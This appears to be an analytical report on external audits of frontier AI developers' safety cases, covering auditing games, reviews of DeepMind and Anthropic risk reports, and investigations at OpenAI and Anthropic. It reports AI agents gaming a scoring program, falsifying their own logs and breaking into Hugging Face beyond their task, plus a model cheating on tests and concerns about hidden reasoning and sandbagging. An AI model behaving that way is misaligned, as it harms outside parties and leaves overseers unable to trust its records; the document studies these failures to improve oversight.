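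The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and a view of that layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. A developer reluctant to open the whole model could therefore show auditors that one layer and lose little of the benefit.

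However, these auditors had learned from labelled examples of one kind of lie. Their score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, and more training examples often lowered it further. Real reviewers rarely know in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure.

### The case against black-box access

Before any of these games, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that outside auditors need more than inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues draw on the paper throughout and cite it for several claims. Black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Deeper access allows a wider range of tests, and fine-tuning gives a better idea of the worst a model can do. Auditors with little technical information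 also struggle to assess what a developer reports. To limit leaks, developers could give deeper access through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers, or let auditors work on site.

The claim in the title has held up well. The API team failed in the hidden-objective game, and transcripts and prompts misled the auditors in the sandbagging game. The evidence for inspecting internals is weaker than one might have expected in 2024, since AuditBench's best tools were black-box and the probes in the sandbagging game were hard to interpret. Access to training data and permission to train the model have worked better so far, although the evidence for each comes from very few trials. An agreement that lets reviewers inspect the weights but withholds the training data and forbids fine-tuning could exclude the most useful kinds of access.

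All these results come from planted behaviours, and nobody knows how well they carry over to behaviour that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a team deliberately training a model to fool auditors may produce something harder to catch than an accident would. The auditors also knew they were in a game, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer of an ordinary release.

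More importantly for safety cases, none of the experiments tested whether knowledge of the organisation helps. The auditors looked for a trait inside a model and didn't have to find out whether an agent had permissions it shouldn't have, whether anybody responded to the monitor's alerts, or what an engineer knew about a weak test. A useful experiment on the coding agent's login would give two teams the same model and transcript, let only one team see the access settings and interview the staff, and compare how often each team identified the right cause.

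### What testers get before release

Testers of commercial models have usually had less access than the auditors in these games. Charnock and colleagues found that testing time before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. For a team of four, a week is about 160 person-hours. The sandbagging team had the same amount of time, but had to divide it among five models, and judged one of them correctly. With up to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but lack the time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Besides causing delay, longer access gives the developer time to change the model, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators saw.

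A November 2025 survey of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, relies largely on the companies' own answers and documents. The times in the table are from this survey, except for Anthropic's, which is from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported for outside testers | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
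| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version, through an API | A week or less |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests; early checkpoints | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access with safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests | More than five weeks |
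| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | The same, with no limit on queries | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | Not stated |

OpenAI named nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, while Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name theirs, which makes their answers hard to check. Access to a model without filters helps testers find out what it can do, because refusals no longer hide its abilities, but it is less useful for finding out why the model behaves as it does. No developer in the survey reported giving testers the weights, the training data or permission to fine-tune. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes activations and relevant training data in what outside evaluators should receive where appropriate.

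The timing of outside testing also matters. xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished before the company's staff began to use the model widely. At OpenAI, testers finished afterwards, so a safety case for a coding agent used by the company's own engineers would have had no outside test results to draw on when that use began.

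## Reviews made from the developer's documents

Some reviewers work from the developer's written argument rather than the model itself, and check whether the argument's conclusion follows from its evidence. Four published reviews of this kind cover one Google DeepMind safety case and three Anthropic documents. The DeepMind reviewers had little more than the published paper, whereas Anthropic shared unpublished text with its reviewers and answered their questions. Comparing the reviews gives some idea of what a developer's cooperation adds.

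### Working from a published paper

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The first step of the argument is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to do such harm under ordinary oversight. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of this requirement in DeepMind's tests. The conclusion follows from these two steps, so a critic has to dispute one of them or question what the conclusion covers.

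*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six outside reviewers. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that safety engineers developed for critical systems. Reviewers go through the claims, arguments and evidence step by step and write down every defeater, a doubt that could overturn that step. The case is complete when the developer has answered each defeater or has assessed and openly accepted the risk it leaves. Reviewers also check the general theories behind the argument and may write counter-cases, structured arguments that the system is not safe. The standard is demanding because no credible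 doubt that could change the conclusion may remain.

To weigh a test result, reviewers ask whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without real stealth would fail a stealth test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model that hides its ability would fail it 80% of the time. A reviewer who was 50% confident that the model lacks stealth would then be only 54% confident after seeing it fail. The DeepMind reviewers tried this kind of exercise but published their grades in words, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

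Many of the reviewers' concerns were about what the safety case covered. They couldn't tell whether it had informed a real release decision or was a research exercise. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the paper, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. They also didn't know which teams would use the model, who would oversee it, or whether "the model" included tools and memory.

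The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of the system, listing eleven components, from the person who sets a task to the process for responding to incidents. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. The other ten matter because they can supply abilities that the model lacks. A system prompt or a stored memory can contain information about where the model is running, and a harness can link many small actions so that none of them sets off an alert.

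The conclusion could also stop being valid without anyone noticing. DeepMind meant it to cover immediate successors for four months. But situational awareness and planning make a product more useful, so the company would be working to improve them during that time. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify which observations would show that the case no longer held.

### Doubts that an answer could settle

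DeepMind could have settled several of these doubts with a short reply, since it knew why it had written the case and who was using the model. Settling the others would have required documents, such as a hazard log or an account of who could shut the model down. As in Dye's example, the reviewers couldn't tell whether nobody had done an analysis or DeepMind had not published it.

More information would have done less to repair the argument itself. The tests of situational awareness recorded what the model did, so neither they nor more tests of the same kind could distinguish a model that lacked awareness from one that had it but did not act on it.

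The first step of the argument also looked weak. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither involved stealth, and in both cases a single change that passed ordinary controls caused the damage.

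These examples are good counterexamples to the claim in DeepMind's diagram that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. They are less effective against the narrower claim in the text about scheming, because both incidents were accidents. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and it is doubtful that either incident would qualify. A definition of severe harm from DeepMind would have narrowed this dispute too.

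Most of the doubts came up when the reviewers first read the paper. If they had been able to go back and forth with the developer, as they recommend, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description instead of reconstructing them. They still recommend that reviewers do some of this work themselves, because people who have already listed the risks are less likely to adopt the developer's list. The best order is probably for reviewers to do their own analysis first, then read the developer's and ask questions.

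The reviewers also recommend asking the developer which parts of its case are weakest. Theory suggests that a developer may answer this kind of comparative question honestly. The reviewers could not estimate how many rounds of questions would fit into a release schedule, and their single round had taken three months.

### What a developer's answers add

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed a much closer exchange with Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, a draft report on sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued in it that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy,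 according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR received the full text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or correct. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought. Such a penalty may simply teach the model to leave those thoughts out, in which case a monitor that reads its reasoning will find nothing wrong.

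Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication within Anthropic. No reader could have found this error in the draft, and a reviewer who accepted the first answer would also have missed it. In the basic theories the developer is fully informed, but here the staff who reported on the company's training were wrong about it.

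METR had to take other answers on trust. Anthropic shared an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The estimate supported the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable, but METR could not check the estimate directly. METR also relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage risks.

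To verify the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is very weak evidence, because if one relevant employee in ten knew of a discrepancy, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 90% of the time. METR would need 22 such interviews for a 90% chance of finding it.

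METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. Two of the remaining significant issues were about reasoning. METR thought the model might have learned to hide bad motives without writing them down, and that it might recognise tests and behave better in them. The third was a lack of information about how Anthropic judged how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which depends on the company's precautions.

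METR also found the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with METR. Readers still don't know what the estimate is or whether it is right.

### Answers that only the reviewer sees

Anthropic and METR repeated the exercise in February 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and the report's full text, including five passages it planned to redact. METR listed 8 significant issues, all about reasoning, and 15 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, METR reviewed it again in March and listed 6 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

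Some of the private answers changed METR's assessment before it published anything. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR at first considered the lack of detail about the scan a significant problem. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which its staff had briefly checked themselves. METR then downgraded the problem to minor.

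The original public report described an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments, while readers of the original report had no reason to change either view.

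METR's main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed misbehaviour because the model could recognise artificial scenarios. METR's own testing gave it some reason to worry, because it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated while measuring how long a task each model could complete. It had found 5 for the model's predecessor, although the test software and cheating checks differed. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

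The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which became the central issue in METR's next review.

### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR published its assessment of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most tests of autonomy that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness.

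METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. The survey questions were the most revealing. The most sceptical answer available was that replacement was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have shown that they unanimously considered replacement unlikely. That answer cannot establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because it covers any estimate from 0% to just under 50%.

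METR classed the small number of respondents as a minor issue. That seems right, since the same answer options would have caused the same problem with 1,600 respondents. METR was more concerned that staff might be poor judges of what AI can do for their work, as its earlier trials with software developers had suggested. The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to the capability level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

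Anthropic had also followed up only with the five employees whose answers were worrying. Three had at first answered that replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic did not recheck the other answers, the follow-up could lower the number of warnings but not raise it.

In March, METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic had pressured the five. By May, it had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. The same correspondence also revealed a mistake that METR had not suspected. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

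METR raised two further objections that did not depend on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for every other field, on the assumption that models would automate it first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from other sciences. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI progress could still accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

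Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and months of public use without a credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the original report. This makes the review a less reassuring example for release decisions, which are made before there is any public use to draw on.

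METR prepared a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the count and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. This version dropped one significant and one minor issue but kept the objections to the answer options, the respondents' judgement and the two gaps in the argument. For future surveys, METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

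### Flaws of argument and missing facts

The findings in these reviews are either flaws in the argument or facts that are missing or false. A reader can find a flawed argument by comparing the conclusion with the reasons given for it, but needs information from outside the documents to find a missing or false fact.

| Finding | Kind | Could a reader of the published text find it? | What could settle it |
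|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Flaw of argument | Yes | Better reasons, or a narrower claim |
| DeepMind: the meaning of "internal deployment" | Missing fact | The reader can see the gap but can't fill it | A reply from DeepMind |
| Anthropic pilot: pressure on the chain of thought | False statement of fact | No | Training records |
| Anthropic pilot: increase in computing power | Unverified fact | No | Records of the training runs |
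| Opus 4.6: faults in the side-task experiment | Missing fact | No | The experiment's code and logs |
| Automated research: AI research as an early indicator | Flaw of argument | Yes | Evidence from other fields |
| Automated research: a missing answer counted as negative | False statement of fact | No | The individual survey responses |

Flaws in the argument and missing facts call for different review arrangements. Reviewers don't need privileged access to find flaws in the argument, so publishing it lets any critic look for them, including those the developer would never have invited. Reviewers need the developer's cooperation to obtain missing facts. They can ask about a gap they notice, but they have no reason to question a confident false statement unless they routinely ask for the evidence behind confident statements.

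Reviewers can see some flaws in reasoning only if they have access to the developer's documents. METR, for example, identified the survey's coarse answer options as a problem from a questionnaire that Anthropic had shared privately. Such documents therefore let reviewers check more of the argument as well as more of the facts.

METR grades "adequacy of information" by whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly and whether a little more would resolve any ambiguity. Readers of METR's summary tables could easily mistake these grades for verification. In the pilot review, METR graded the information behind all three of Anthropic's main claims "sufficient", even though it could not check the estimate of computing power that supported the first. The eight significant issues in the February review were all about reasoning. This may mean that Anthropic's facts were sound, but it may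 also mean that reviewers of documents are best able to check reasoning.

### Good faith and blind spots

When METR published the pilot review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Without forging documents, such a developer could answer each question narrowly, choose favourable samples of data, or describe an awkward experiment as unfinished. It could also choose a more lenient reviewer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews but did not.

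Document reviews are still worthwhile when the developer is honest. *Lessons from External Review* argues that outsiders reveal blind spots that internal teams may have come to regard as normal. Anthropic's experience supports this. The mistaken answer about training pressure and the miscounted survey response look like ordinary errors by people close to the work, and they came to light only because METR asked questions. Anthropic also had internal reviewers, but the miscount was still in the report METR received.

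This argument doesn't answer METR's concern, because catching honest mistakes is a different task from catching deception. The reviewers also agreed that the Anthropic models posed little risk, and a developer loses little by answering fully when the answers are unlikely to stop a release. With a more dangerous model, the developer would have more to lose from an honest answer, so a review that depends on good faith would be less reliable.

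One of METR's requests was that Anthropic let employees read the company's checklist answers, so that those who recognised a false answer could report it. This would make deception harder without giving the reviewer more documents. If 30 employees recognised a false answer and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 79%. The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues who work for the same company, and often own shares in it, may all stay silent for the same reasons.

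## Investigations carried out inside the developers

A reviewer inside the company can test its systems directly, whereas a document review depends on what the developer has written down and how it answers questions. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a three-week exercise in which David Rein, one of its staff, tested part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He found several weaknesses, some of which would not have been obvious without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. None severely undermined the main claims of the sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

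METR's document review of that report had mainly examined its reasoning, whereas Rein's exercise added facts about how the safeguards worked in practice. At first, his 26-page report went only to Anthropic and, in redacted form, to some of his METR colleagues, because confidentiality limited what he could share with them. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

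### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved and why, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

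The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they asked how it had put together the data, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work.

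By then they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, and three people would each have had to read about 72 a day to finish them in those six days. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Over the investigation, they used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The automated sorting of messages was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged those two categories.

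The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Logs are usually hard information, but the agents under investigation had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and they had falsified entries on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

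### Why the agents acted

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had unintentionally included some broken ones. These agents looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. They also wrongly believed that it would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right. The attack grew out of their joint efforts to get around this imagined check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents that joined in had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

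This conclusion about the agents' immediate aim seems fairly well supported, because the agents sent the messages to one another as part of their work and the investigators could compare them with each agent's private reasoning. Someone who knew only that agents in a test had broken into the site of a company that hosts datasets would probably have guessed that they were looking for the answers.

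It is harder to say why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company. For the coding agent's unauthorised login, the test environment was certainly part of the cause, since the tasks were broken and the isolation failed. But rewards in earlier training might also have taught the models to get a passing score by any available means. Checking this would require the scored training attempts and earlier checkpoints, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI called one of the models involved, which was unreleased, "highly-persistent". This suggests a trait that training could have strengthened, but checking whether it did would require the training records.

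The investigators also worked mainly from records of one episode, which can't show what the agents would have done under other conditions. New trials could help. For example, a tester could truthfully tell the same models that the scoring program checks only the final answer. If the models then stopped trying to investigate the program, their false belief about it was probably a necessary part of the cause. If they carried on, a broader tendency to cheat would become a more likely explanation.

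OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis included only the records of those that had taken part in the shared message board. It therefore couldn't show how many agents with broken tasks had given up or reported the problem. If nearly all had, the attackers would be unusual cases that happened to find one another, but the problem would be much more general if most agents with broken tasks had joined in as soon as they found the board.

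METR had listed most of these questions in a proposal for such investigations, published the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that answering these questions could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind, and it also did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

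OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report. The private report had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in the public version. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers of the public report are therefore less able to judge the agents' tone and exact meaning, but they are probably not missing a major finding.

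The investigators' own concerns were the more worrying influence on the report. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their claims. They also revised emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. An outsider can't tell how much any of this changed the report. Cotra still called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

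### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next investigation, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly accelerate AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work done at the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 person-weeks.

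*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, contains much of METR's own account of its access (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute budgets, records of efficiency improvements, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most at the company about measuring the speed-up in AI R&D, met frequently with its team, collected data and helped with the analysis.

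The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. The help from the two researchers also carried a risk, because an outside team that learns how to read a company's data from the people who produced it may also adopt their mistakes.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The table shows METR's estimates alongside an earlier one by Anthropic.

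| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
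| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the index estimate because it reflects only one method of analysis. Under the least favourable analysis choices, the pace had hardly changed. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers are included: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

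METR also warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. For example, a gain of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an early pace of 10 points, but only 1.4 times an early pace of 13.5. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

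### What the unreleased models added

A system card is the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card to about 1.9. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

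The newest models raised the figure because they scored higher than the earlier trend predicted. As a rough illustration, if progress ran at 1.7 times the old pace for nine months and 2.5 times the old pace for the next three, it would average 1.9 times the old pace over the year. METR's statistical fit was more complicated, but the newest models affect it for the same reason.

The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, which contains both figures. The unreleased models were more useful for determining whether progress over the past year was steadily faster or jumped once. As thezvi points out, the public models could be explained by a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. If the old pace were 10 points a year, a jump of 4.5 points would bring the total gain six months after October 2025 to 9.5 points, the same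 as steady growth of 19 points a year. After twelve months, the totals would be 14.5 points with the jump and 19 with steady growth. Only later models can therefore distinguish the two accounts, and the latest were unreleased models inside Anthropic.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, another judgement that outsiders could not easily have made. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes probably important in late 2025. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

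METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to make a large acceleration unlikely. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had about doubled. Reviewers are somewhat more convincing when they change their minds than when they find what they expected.

### Why a twelvefold gain can mean a doubling

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered such answers hard to interpret and concluded only that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

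Both figures can be right. If AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at tasks that used to fill 55% of their week, and doesn't help with the rest, their total output doubles. Someone answering a quick poll may think mainly of the tasks where AI helps. Faster researchers may also have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power, so the company's models may not improve as fast as its staff work.

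There are also reasons to doubt the answers. METR had already argued in its May review that staff may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR thought even those figures might be too high. Anthropic's employees have better tools, which could explain part of the difference.

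Records of code output don't depend on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, before METR's assessment began, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to this figure and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which he could not check with public data. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

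### What the redactions leave to trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

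As Dye's model suggests, this table is useful because readers at least know that certain evidence exists, but they don't know which conclusion it supports. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own team and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. A different expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

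In Stein's terms, the redactions turned hard information into soft information. METR could check figures on training and efficiency, but readers have only METR's word for what those figures imply. The redactions most limit what readers can check about future progress. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether progress could become still faster depends heavily on that analysis, and METR itself was not confident in it. Readers can at least compare the estimate of past progress with public benchmark scores.

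ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument against publishing the details, but it would not justify withholding them from a second evaluator bound to secrecy, who could report whether METR had interpreted them sensibly.

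It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome fast progress. A high estimate also supports its chief executive's call in September for the industry to slow down, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its models are below its own warning thresholds. In simple models of biased reporting, the reviewer knows which way the developer leans, but METR's readers can't easily tell.

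### The early-warning threshold

On the day it published the assessment, METR released a review of what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report. The report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests no longer showed its models' limits.

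METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly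 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference in wording matters because an estimate just below a threshold leaves a substantial chance that the true value is above it. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, but a central value of 1.8 still leaves a chance of about 25%. With any realistic uncertainty, "not yet" conveys more confidence than the private report did. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before a danger is certain, so even a 25% chance is worth mentioning.

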